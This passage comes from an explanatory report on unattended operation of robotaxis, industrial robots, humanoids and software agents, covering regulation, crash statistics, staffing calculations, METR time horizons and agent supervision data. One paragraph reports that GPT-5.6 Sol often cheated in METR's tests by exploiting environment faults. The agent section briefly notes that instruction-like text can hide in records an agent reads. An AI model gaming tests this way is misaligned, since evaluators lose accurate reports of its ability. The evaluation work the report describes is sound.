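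Germany also comes closest to limiting how long the vehicle may run unattended, because it requires a daily inspection, which can find faults the car hasn't detected, such as a cracked sensor cover. The British definition of autonomy has a different purpose, which is to prevent a company from calling a car autonomous while someone in an office watches it constantly, ready to brake.

California's 30-second limit, which took effect in July 2026, directly addresses the kind of delay that dispatchers faced in the power cut. According to KQED, it applies to calls from first responders. It does not limit how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request, so an operator could answer every first responder's call on time and still leave hundreds of cars waiting.

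None of these rules sets how many cars one person may look after. That is probably wise, because a fixed ratio would soon be out of date as cars improved, and no affordable ratio would cover a surge like the one in the staffing calculation. SFMTA's more useful proposal is for California to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to make companies test them with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, if necessary, on the road. These tests could show, before a real power cut, whether 70 people can handle a thousand requests.

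The office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards in the United States for running driverless cars with remote staff. It has announced a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, connection delays and reporting. UN Regulation 185 will cover driverless vehicles in countries that apply it.

### What the crash record shows

The stalled cars are weak evidence of how often driverless cars hit people. The best evidence comes from Waymo, because it has driven the most miles without anyone at the wheel. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of those miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

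Waymo's cars had about 0.04 crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death per million miles, 85 per cent fewer than human drivers, who had about 0.23. Waymo's rate was 96 per cent lower for injury crashes between vehicles at junctions and 92 per cent lower for crashes that injured pedestrians.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. At those rates, the cars had two, and human drivers would have had about 13 over the same distance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 39 to 99 per cent, so the cars probably do cause fewer of these crashes, but how many fewer is uncertain. The data can't show whether the cars kill fewer people, because at the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have fewer than one fatal crash in that distance.

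There are other reasons for caution. The researchers worked for Waymo, although peer reviewers examined their methods and the company publishes its crash data. Police records miss many minor crashes, so the human figures depend on an estimate of how many are missing. The human benchmark also includes old cars and drunk or tired drivers, so the comparison doesn't show how Waymo would fare against a sober driver in a new car. The study compared driving on ordinary streets, so it is weak evidence about the freeways California later barred the cars from.

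Waymo claimed in February 2026 that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles. The figure has not been peer-reviewed, but it is consistent with the published study, and the greater distance makes chance a less likely explanation.

The crash record is good evidence that a car can steer and brake on city streets without a person ready to take over, because remote assistants respond too slowly to prevent a collision. It is weaker evidence that the car could operate without remote assistants, because the cars drove those miles with assistants available to answer questions, and nobody has published an estimate of what the crash rate would have been without them.

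Crash rates also leave out much of the harm from a bad hand-back, such as the 40 minutes that the ambulance lost in San Francisco. A city that approves a fleet should therefore set separate limits for crashes, minutes spent blocking traffic and delays to emergency vehicles, and should ask for figures for the worst day as well as the average.

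## Running warehouse and factory robots unattended

A robot that stops in a locked warehouse usually delays only its owner's orders, whereas a robotaxi that stops in the wrong place can hold up an ambulance. The owner can therefore leave the warehouse robot unattended for longer and accept that it will sometimes stand still until somebody comes.

The owner also controls much of the robot's surroundings. She can level the floor, keep the lights on, choose which goods arrive and decide who may come in. Because the robot travels the same aisles every day, many of its problems should turn up within a few weeks. She can then remove their causes or add the problems to the list of hand-back events.

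Stopping a robot still reduces output, and the loss depends on where it stops. Suppose ten robots each move 30 shelves an hour. If one breaks down in a side bay and waits 20 minutes for a technician, the warehouse loses 10 shelf movements. If it breaks down in the main aisle and traps the other nine for the same 20 minutes, the warehouse loses 100.

In a few cases, a stopped robot is dangerous even when people are locked out of the area. An arm may be holding a heavy casting, or a damaged battery may catch fire after the robot has parked. In July 2021, three robots collided on the storage grid of Ocado's warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and started a fire. A site that runs without people needs fire detection that works independently of the robots and alerts someone outside the building.

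### Protective stops and restarts

A protective stop halts a machine's movement to prevent an injury. A sensor can trigger it without human help. Restarting is harder to automate, because something has to confirm that the danger has gone.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), normally requires a person to restart a stopped machine by deliberately operating a control, whatever caused the stop. But a machine in automatic mode may restart on its own if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The designer therefore has to ask whether the sensors can show that nobody is still in danger.

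| Cause of the stop | Can the robot restart by itself? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in front of a transport robot | Usually | The robot's scanner still covers the path and can detect that she has left |
| Somebody breaks a light beam at the entrance to a robot cell | Only if other sensors cover the whole cell | She may be standing inside, beyond the beam |
| Somebody opens the door of a cell large enough to walk into | Only if other sensors cover the whole cell | The door may have closed behind her |
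| Somebody presses the emergency stop | No | Under the regulation, releasing the button may permit a restart but must not cause one |
| The network fails and comes back | Only if nobody could have entered unnoticed | The regulation forbids an unexpected start when the connection returns |

Like the sensors, a person restarting a cell remotely may not detect everyone in the danger zone. The regulation requires that an operator at any control position can make sure nobody is in the danger zone, or that the machine can't start while somebody is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or prevent the start. A remote worker whose camera doesn't show the area behind the conveyor shouldn't be able to restart the arm based on that picture alone.

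While a technician is inside the cell with a handheld controller, nobody in the office should be able to start the robot arm. The regulation requires that using one control position lock out the others, except for their stop buttons. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for robot cells, has a new section on local control, remote control and a single point of control.

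The new edition also adds a "normal stop". According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, this should halt the robot safely, for example without letting go of its load, and is meant to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Workers who have no convenient way to pause a robot while they free a trapped box will probably press the emergency stop, which requires a manual restart each time.

Estimating how long a robot can run alone requires counting both its protective stops and how many of them need a person to clear. A transport robot might make 40 protective stops in a night and resume by itself after 39 of them, once people and other robots have moved out of its way. Its unattended run ends at the one stop that needs a person.

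### Mobile transport robots

Transport robots carry shelves, pallets or bins between fixed points. They stop for people and obstacles, and they may lose track of their position, run low on charge or lose their connection. The fleet's software can resolve some of these stops by rerouting the robot. If it can't, a dispatcher closes the aisle on the map and sends a technician to move the obstacle.

Sending a technician in to fix a fault can stop more robots than the fault did, because the others have to keep clear of the technician. In 2019 Amazon described a vest for staff who enter its fenced robot areas, for example to pick up a fallen product. Robots detect the vest from a distance, slow down and steer around the wearer, so robots elsewhere on the floor can keep working.

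ISO 3691-4, the main safety standard for these machines, covers automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots, including those whose automatic mode an operator has to start or enable (ISO, 2023). It doesn't cover remotely controlled trucks. A buyer whose supplier plans to free stranded robots by driving them remotely should ask which rules apply.

The standard's braking rules show why an operating envelope matters. ANSI, the American standards institute, explains that the brakes must come on when the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering, and that they must stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres a second, detects people 3 metres ahead and takes 0.3 seconds to react. On a dry floor it brakes at 1 metre per second squared and needs 2.6 metres to stop:

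2 × 0.3 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.6

On a wet floor, the robot might brake at only 0.7 metres per second squared. It would then need almost 3.5 metres to stop and would hit somebody standing at the edge of its detection range. The "dry floor" entry in the specification is therefore a safety limit, and if the roof leaks, the robot must either hand control back to a person or slow to about 1.8 metres per second.

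Warehouse operators share responsibility for keeping to such limits. ISO 3691-4 applies to them as well as to manufacturers, according to *Updated edition of ISO 3691-4 published* (2023) by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. The standard also sets performance levels, or grades of reliability, for detecting people, changing operating modes and braking.

Few warehouse operators publish how often people have to help their robots. When Amazon announced its millionth robot in July 2025, it didn't say how often its robots needed help. Some of the better evidence on long unattended runs comes from research on indoor robots outside warehouses and factories. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2017) describes mobile robots that ran in offices and a care home for a combined 104 days over four deployments and travelled 116 kilometres.

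The project measured how long each robot system ran before it needed an expert. Help that ordinary staff could easily give didn't end the run. This measure suits a developer who wants to know when to send an engineer, but it can mislead a buyer. If a caretaker freed a robot from a doorway twice a day for 26 days, the run would still count as 26 days, even though the robot had needed help 52 times. A buyer should ask about every time anyone touched the robot, restarted it or answered a question from it.

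### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a supervisor

The Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG. It replaces a directive from 2006 and adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which would include most warehouse transport robots.

Such a machine has to work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. It may need both, depending on the maker's risk assessment. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a remote order, so a supervisor who presses "start" at the wrong moment shouldn't be able to drive it into somebody.

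Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function. The European Union defines this as remote surveillance that is "non permanent", through a device that receives information or alerts and can give the machine limited orders. The only orders the supervisor may give are to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The function must allow these orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working.

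Under these rules, the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active. Since the surveillance need not be permanent, this probably means that the link must be working and that alerts must be able to reach a supervisor. On that reading, a robot may run unwatched as long as a supervisor can be reached. A network failure would stop the whole fleet, so the warehouse needs a network about as reliable as its robots.

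The short list of permitted orders doesn't clearly cover route changes. Remote staff at a robotaxi company can suggest a path around an obstacle, but a warehouse supervisor who tells a robot to use aisle 6 instead of aisle 5 is not stopping it, starting it or moving it to safety. The regulation presumably allows fleet software to assign routes as part of the robot's normal task, but its wording doesn't make clear where task planning ends and supervision begins. The official guide may clarify this, since IBF Solutions reports that one of the guide's drafting groups deals with autonomous mobile machines.

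The regulation sets no maximum unattended period, but it requires the maker's instructions to state the type and frequency of inspections needed for safety. This gives the buyer an initial upper limit on unattended running. The regulation also requires makers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which fits Bainbridge's evidence on how quickly attention fades. A supplier would have trouble defending a design that relies on a guard watching forty camera feeds from midnight to six.

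If a fault in unsupervised machinery could endanger people, the machine must give a warning by sound or light. Nobody will notice that warning in an empty building, so a buyer who plans to leave machines running unattended at night should also specify an alarm that alerts someone by phone, and then someone else if the first person doesn't answer.

### Picking arms

A picking arm takes single items out of a bin and puts them into a customer's order. It stops more often than a transport robot because the goods vary so much. It may fail to grip a bag of screws, lift two shirts at once, drop a bottle or find something it can't identify. It can try another grip by itself, and it may use a method such as conformal prediction to decide when to ask a person for help.

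Many of these calls don't require a visit. The arm sends a picture to a remote worker, who marks a place to grip or says which item it is. Plus One Robotics, an American company that sells such a service, has said that one person can look after as many as 50 robots. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many calls each robot makes, how long each call takes and how often someone on the floor had to clear a jam.

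The best evidence on picking at scale comes from Amazon's own researchers. In *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success*, Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 394,000 picks to predict which grip was most likely to work. Robot arms using the model separated up to 5 million packages a day from unsorted piles and handled more than 200 million during the evaluation. The study focuses on whether picks succeed rather than on how much labour the failures cause.

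Even a rare problem adds up at 5 million packages a day. If 1 package in 200 needed a minute of somebody's time, there would be 25,000 calls a day, enough to keep 52 people busy for eight hours each. If the rate were 1 in 20,000, the calls would take one person about four hours.

The first part of ISO 10218 covers the robot arm, and the second covers the complete application, from integration and commissioning to maintenance (ISO, 2025). ANSI lists picking and packing among the uses of robots covered by the first part. A buyer needs evidence of compliance with both parts, because a safe arm can become dangerous when it is fitted with a sharp gripper or placed next to a conveyor that can trap a hand.

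How the arm is approved depends partly on whether its AI has a safety function. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only improves performance doesn't count. A model that chooses where to grip a shampoo bottle would therefore normally not have a safety function, but a camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person would. Gowling WLG says the Machinery Regulation will require an independent body to certify machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions.

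The Social Europe opinion piece *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticizes the Omnibus for leaving a gap until the new AI requirements for machinery apply, possibly as late as August 2028. Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI fails to detect a worker and keeps no record that would explain why. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, points out that the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in the meantime and that manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act.

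The objection is partly right, because the regulation does require some machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to keep data on their safety decisions for a year. But the only purpose of this record is to let the maker prove compliance if an authority asks. A warehouse that wants to investigate its own accidents should make sure its contract guarantees access to the data.

The simplest approach for most picking cells is to keep AI out of the safety functions. A fence, a locked door and a light curtain can protect people even when the model's grips are poor. The owner can then judge the model by how many orders it gets right and how often it calls for human help.

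### Machining overnight

In a machining cell, a robot loads and unloads a machine that cuts metal parts. In "lights-out" production, the cell runs with nobody in the building. It can run unattended much longer than a picking arm because every part has the same shape and arrives in the same position.

The best-known figure for unsupervised running, also one of the longest, comes from *Fade to Black* (2003), a magazine article by Null and Caulfield. It reported that robots at a factory of the Japanese company FANUC were building other robots and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days at a time. This maximum came from the company and is more than twenty years old. It doesn't show how often the factory reached 30 days, or how many people prepared the materials and repaired the machines between runs.

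In an ordinary workshop, the supply of material often limits how long a robot cell can run unattended. If a rack holds 24 metal blanks and each takes 35 minutes, the cell has 14 hours of work, from six in the evening until eight in the morning. Tools may wear out sooner. A drill that lasts 60 minutes and cuts for 6 minutes in each part wears out after 10 parts, so the machine needs three drills to finish the rack and must change them itself.

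The cell may also stop because a tool breaks, metal shavings jam the door, coolant runs low or a part slips in the gripper. The machine then sends a message to a technician at home, who might be able to skip the damaged part remotely and start the next, but somebody has to come in to remove tangled shavings. The door must stay locked until the spindle stops, because the regulation requires locked guards where a person could otherwise reach a part before it stops moving.

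Suppose faults that stop the cell arise at random, on average once every 40 hours. The chance of a 14-hour night without one is about 70 per cent. If nobody comes in until morning, the cell will work for an average of 11.8 of the 14 hours:

40 × (1 − e^(−14/40)) ≈ 11.8

If each lost hour costs £40, stoppages cost an average of about £88 a night, far less than the wages of a technician who stays with the machine all night. Lights-out production can therefore pay even when the cell stops on three nights in ten.

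Calling in a technician may still be worthwhile some nights. If a visit costs £120 and he needs an hour to arrive and restart the cell, the visit saves money only when more than four hours of work remain. The specification could require the machine to phone him if it stops before 4 a.m. and to leave a message for the morning if it stops later. This rule is acceptable only because the stopped cell is safe, whereas a smoke alarm has to reach somebody at any hour.

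Faults that don't stop the machine may cost more than those that do. If a drill chips on the second part and the machine doesn't detect it, the cell will spoil 9 parts before it changes to the next drill. A probe that measures every fourth part would find the damage at part 4 and limit the loss to 3 parts. The longer the cell runs unattended, the more it has to measure its own work, and somebody should regularly check the probe against a part of known size.

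### Humanoid robots on trial

Humanoid robots have two arms and usually walk on two legs. Their makers hope to use them in workplaces designed for people without rebuilding the site. Most of what the public knows about their performance comes from the makers.

In November 2025 Figure, an American company, reported on a trial at BMW's car factory in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Its Figure 02 robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding. According to the company, they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. Figure aimed for no interventions and more than 99 per cent correct placements per shift, but it didn't publish the number of interventions.

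The totals give an average of 72 parts an hour. In a ten-hour shift, a robot that barely met the 99 per cent target would misplace about seven parts. If each error stopped the line until somebody corrected it, the robot would need help roughly every 80 minutes. The running hours don't show how long the robot worked between interventions.

Agility Robotics, another American company, said in the same month that its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. The count is evidence of sustained paid work on a simple task, but it doesn't show how many containers the robots dropped, how often engineers reset the robots or whether anybody helped remotely.

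Trial results are harder to interpret when the supplier's own engineers are close to a new robot, as they often are, because they may notice a problem before it leads to a call for help. A buyer should repeat the trial with only the staff who would be there on an ordinary shift.

Stopping is also less safe for a humanoid than for the other robots. A wheeled robot can switch off its motors and stay where it is, while a robot that balances on two legs may fall on somebody if it loses power. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, and lets a maker leave out an emergency stop that wouldn't reduce the risk. It also permits a stop that keeps the power on, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state.

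A humanoid's fallback might therefore be to put down its load, crouch or sit, and then switch off. This takes a few seconds, and a sudden electrical fault may not leave enough time. Until makers can prove that their robots fall rarely and harmlessly, it is safest to keep people at least a robot's height away, but this removes much of the advantage of a robot designed to work among people. ISO has been preparing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

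### How many picking cells one person can serve

A picking cell is a good test of the blank specification because it needs both frequent help and regular checks. If an arm makes 600 picks an hour and 1 in 200 picks needs help, a person must help every 20 minutes on average. If help takes 1 minute, the fan-out formula gives an upper limit of 21 cells per person.

The 1-minute average may include calls of very different lengths. If 9 in 10 calls take 30 seconds on a screen and the rest take 5.5 minutes beside the cell, the average is 1 minute. A supplier who timed only the on-screen calls would report 30 seconds, which would suggest that one person could serve 41 cells.

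One person can serve 21 cells only if the calls never coincide. The table gives estimates for calls that arrive at random and take 1 minute on average, with wide variation.

| Cells per person | Average wait before help starts | Share of time each cell is working | Share of the person's time spent on calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 95% | 5% |
| 5 | 13 seconds | 94% | 24% |
| 10 | 39 seconds | 92% | 46% |
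| 15 | 1 minute 23 seconds | 89% | 67% |
| 21 | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 83% | 87% |

Ten cells per person is a reasonable choice. The attendant also has to inspect each cell, and if this takes 5 minutes every 3.5 hours, ten cells take up another 24 per cent of her time, bringing the total to about 70 per cent. With 15 cells, the total would exceed 100 per cent, although in the table she seems to have a third of her day free.

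Ten cells are still too many for one attendant if a common cause makes them all need help. For example, a popular product might arrive in shiny new packaging that makes 1 pick in 20 fail. If all ten cells handled only that product, they could create 300 minutes of work an hour, enough for five people. The attendant should be able to remove the product from every cell's approved list at once and send those orders to staff who pick by hand.

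### The completed specification

The cell in this specification has a fence, a locked door and a scale that weighs every finished order. The figures are invented, but each follows from something a buyer could measure.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick single items from bins into order boxes. People decide what to do with damaged goods | The arm can detect a dented tin but can't judge whether a customer would accept it |
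| Operating envelope | Dry goods on an approved list, up to 2 kg each, with the door shut | Staff have tested these goods with this suction cup, and new packaging is a likely cause of failed grips |
| Unattended period | 3.5 hours between inspections of the suction cup, camera and scale. "Unattended" means that nobody watches the cell, though somebody can always be reached | A cracked cup tears after 8 hours and takes 1 hour to replace, so this leaves two chances to find the crack |
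| Hand-back events | Three failed grips; more than one plausible item; wrong weight; a dropped item or jam; suction 20 per cent below normal; an open door; less than 20 minutes' supply of empty boxes; two missed check-ins from the attendant | The cell can detect each of these, and a person can do something useful about it |
| Receiver | One attendant for ten cells, with a screen and camera pictures at a desk beside them. The shift supervisor is the backup | She can answer most calls from the desk and can walk to any cell within a minute |
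| Time allowed | 2 minutes for a question on the screen, 15 minutes for a visit | The average wait is 39 seconds, so 2 minutes allows for some calls that coincide. A cell that stands idle for 15 minutes loses 150 picks |
| Fallback | For an unanswered question, put the order on a side conveyor and start the next, until six orders are waiting. For a jam, low suction or an open door, stop with the load supported and stay stopped | A late order costs less than an idle cell. The goods are dry and the cell is fenced, so it can safely wait until the next shift |
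| Evidence | A log of every call, reset and visit over four weeks of normal shifts, the results of stop tests, and the inspection records. Review after three months, or after any change of software or packaging | A log that left out resets or remote answers would make the cell look more independent than it is |

An inspection has to include checking the suction cup for cracks, making sure the camera lens is clean, and testing the scale with a known weight. Answering a call from the robot does not count as an inspection, because pictures of the goods won't show a crack on the back of the cup.

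The scale deserves this attention because it catches errors the arm can't. If the arm's camera mistakes a 200-gram jar for a 300-gram one, the arm will record a successful pick, but the order will be 100 grams too light. If the scale has also drifted, the arm could make up to 2,100 picks before the next inspection. The scale can't detect a red shirt packed in place of a blue one of the same weight, so the warehouse may also want to scan each item's barcode.

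The side conveyor lets the cell run longer unattended, although it does not improve the arm itself. If the arm had to wait for every answer, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of working through the attendant's half-hour break. With the conveyor, it can keep working with up to six questions unanswered, so it runs for a little over two hours on average. There is about an even chance that something in the cell will need a visit from a person before then, so the supervisor still has to cover the break.

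The cell could not run unattended all night under these conditions. An eight-hour shift would bring about 24 calls for help, and at least two of them would probably need someone to fix the problem by hand. For a 90 per cent chance of a night without calls, the arm could need help only about once in 46,000 picks. If the owner wants to run it unattended overnight, she could give it only boxes of the same size and leave the bags of screws for the morning.

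## Letting software agents work unattended

A software agent uses a language model to choose a tool, such as one that runs code or sends a message. The model reads the result and chooses again until the task seems finished. A picking arm that fails will stop inside its fence, usually holding one item, but a software agent has no such fence, and what it leaves behind when it stops depends on what it was doing.

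Suppose a wholesaler leaves an agent to move 40,000 customer records to a new database overnight. She can limit which systems it may open, but she can't keep its surroundings constant the way a warehouse owner can. An old record may contain a note that reads like an instruction. Two permitted actions, such as exporting a file and sending an email, may together deliver the customer list to a stranger.

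The agent also processes two records a second, so the job takes about five and a half hours. If it starts putting postcodes in the wrong field, it damages 1,200 records in the ten minutes a manager needs to read an alert and open her laptop.

Stopping can do harm too. If the agent halts after 23,000 records, the morning's orders may go to either database. The agent needs to work in units that it can finish or undo, such as batches of 500 records that the new database accepts completely or not at all. Stopping then loses at most one batch, or about four minutes' work.

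### What METR's time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50 per cent.

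METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is a measure of difficulty, not of how long an agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one that worked four times as fast would need 4 hours for a task that takes a person 16. A long job can also consist of short tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning the wholesaler's records are a very short task done 40,000 times.

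A time horizon also doesn't establish how long an agent should be allowed to run unattended. An agent fails half of the tasks at its 50 per cent horizon, and METR's tests don't measure how much damage a failure would do in somebody's accounts.

In May 2026, METR's estimated time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80 per cent. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, only 31 of which, out of 228, are 8 hours or longer (METR, 2026).

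A month later, METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much measurements of long time horizons can depend on scoring choices. The model often cheated, for example by exploiting faults in the test environment. METR (2026) estimated a 50 per cent horizon of about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

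METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving but remained weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

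### From half the time to 99 times in 100

Few owners would leave an agent alone with their customer records if it failed half the time. To estimate how short a task must be for the agent to succeed more often, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. Its 50 per cent horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. If *h* is that half-life and *t* the length of the task, the chance of success is:

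*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task for a required success rate:

*t* = *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5)

With a half-life of 16 hours, the results are:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute 23 seconds |

The chance of success falls steeply because in this model one failed step ruins the whole task, as in the fifty-step merger of two customer lists. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80 per cent of five-hour tasks succeeds at 64 per cent of ten-hour ones. Ord found that the model fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did, though he did not run a formal statistical comparison.

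### Why the measured figure is lower

With a half-life of 16 hours, the half-life model predicts 80 per cent success on tasks lasting 5 hours 9 minutes, but the measured figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. The real gap may be wider, since 16 hours is a lower bound for the half-life.

One explanation is that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* describes the analysis by Gus Hamilton that persuaded him of this in February 2026. Alongside the half-life, Hamilton used a second number, *k*, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it declines. For AI agents, *k* was about 0.6. With the same 16-hour half-life, that would give 80 per cent success on tasks of about 2 hours 25 minutes, and 99 per cent on tasks of about 50 seconds, compared with 14 minutes if the rate were constant. The measured task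 length for 80 per cent success lies between the two models' predictions.

An agent's failure rate may fall over time because some tasks are harder for agents than others of the same length, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty does vary in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer should find out which of these groups her task resembles before she relies on an average success rate.

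Errors in the human times could also produce the gap. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the leading models' 50 per cent horizons by around 30 per cent and raise their 80 per cent horizons by around 20 per cent, with wide uncertainty about both. Those corrections would give Mythos a 50 per cent horizon of 11.2 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3.7 hours, a ratio of 0.33, close to the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. Measurement error could therefore account for the entire gap, although it would be rash to conclude that it does.

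The 99 per cent figure is far less certain than the 80 per cent one. METR doesn't publish it, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. The 14-minute figure is in the middle of that range, so cutting a task from 14 minutes to 5 might not make the agent noticeably more reliable.

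### Success rates in ordinary work

Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an automatic score, which everyday work often lacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed its researchers' real tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. On METR's test, those rates would give a 50 per cent horizon of under three hours.

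Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures like these to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. He is right that a buyer shouldn't base plans on the benchmark. The comparison over time is less reliable because staff may give agents harder tasks as the models improve, a caution reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

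The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Outside software, METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to work from what it sees on a screen. If that ratio still held, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to about 10 to 24 minutes for an agent that had to click through the wholesaler's old ordering system.

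### How long people leave agents alone

The most detailed data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and on other companies' use of its models. Anthropic measured how long each "turn" lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, it asked a question or the user interrupted.

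The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of the increase.

Experienced users supervised differently from new ones:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
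|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude may act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people watch carefully. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent were to supply missing information or corrections. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, people already had enough help to carry on alone. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they interrupt to give information or corrections in about 3 turns in 100. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

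Claude stopped by itself more often than people interrupted it, and it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request, and 11 per cent were to get approval. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

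A separate sample covered 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built. About 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 per cent seemed irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions and tended to overstate human involvement, so 73 per cent is an upper bound. Nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can test work before releasing it, but lawyers or accountants might find supervision harder.

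Evidence from outside Anthropic is more limited. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, combined Claude Code records with measures of developers' output. It examined supervision over whole sessions because output is easier to match to a session than to a turn. Sessions are also the better unit for a buyer, since an agent that needs correcting after each of ten 45-minute turns has not worked unattended for a day. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention in the first seven months of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

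The amount of work to supervise is growing quickly. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four at once. A researcher who did nothing but check that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

### When an agent should stop and ask

The case against fully autonomous agents is largely about what happens when nobody can stop them, so before she goes home, the wholesaler should decide which events will stop her agent. Five kinds of event cover most of what could go wrong. The limits in the table are invented.

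| Event | Limit for the record-moving agent | What enforces it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Deleting the old database, or emailing any customer | The permission system, which holds the action | Continues with other records |
| Leaving the authorised scope | Any attempt to use a system or password that isn't on its list | Access controls, which refuse and alert the manager | Stops, and doesn't look for another way in |
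| Spending or time limit | £150, or 4 hours since the last review | A budget cap and a timer outside the agent | Finishes or undoes the current batch, then waits |
| Repeated failure | The same batch fails twice, or 5 records in a batch fail a format check | A counter in the program that runs the agent | Undoes the batch and calls the manager |
| Unclear instructions | Two records for one customer with different addresses | The agent, backed by an automatic search for duplicates | Sets both records aside with a question |

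The owner can enforce the first four without relying on the model's judgement. Unclear instructions are harder to handle, because an agent may misread one without detecting that it is unclear. Where a mistake would be serious, she should replace the ambiguity with a fixed rule, as the search for duplicates does here.

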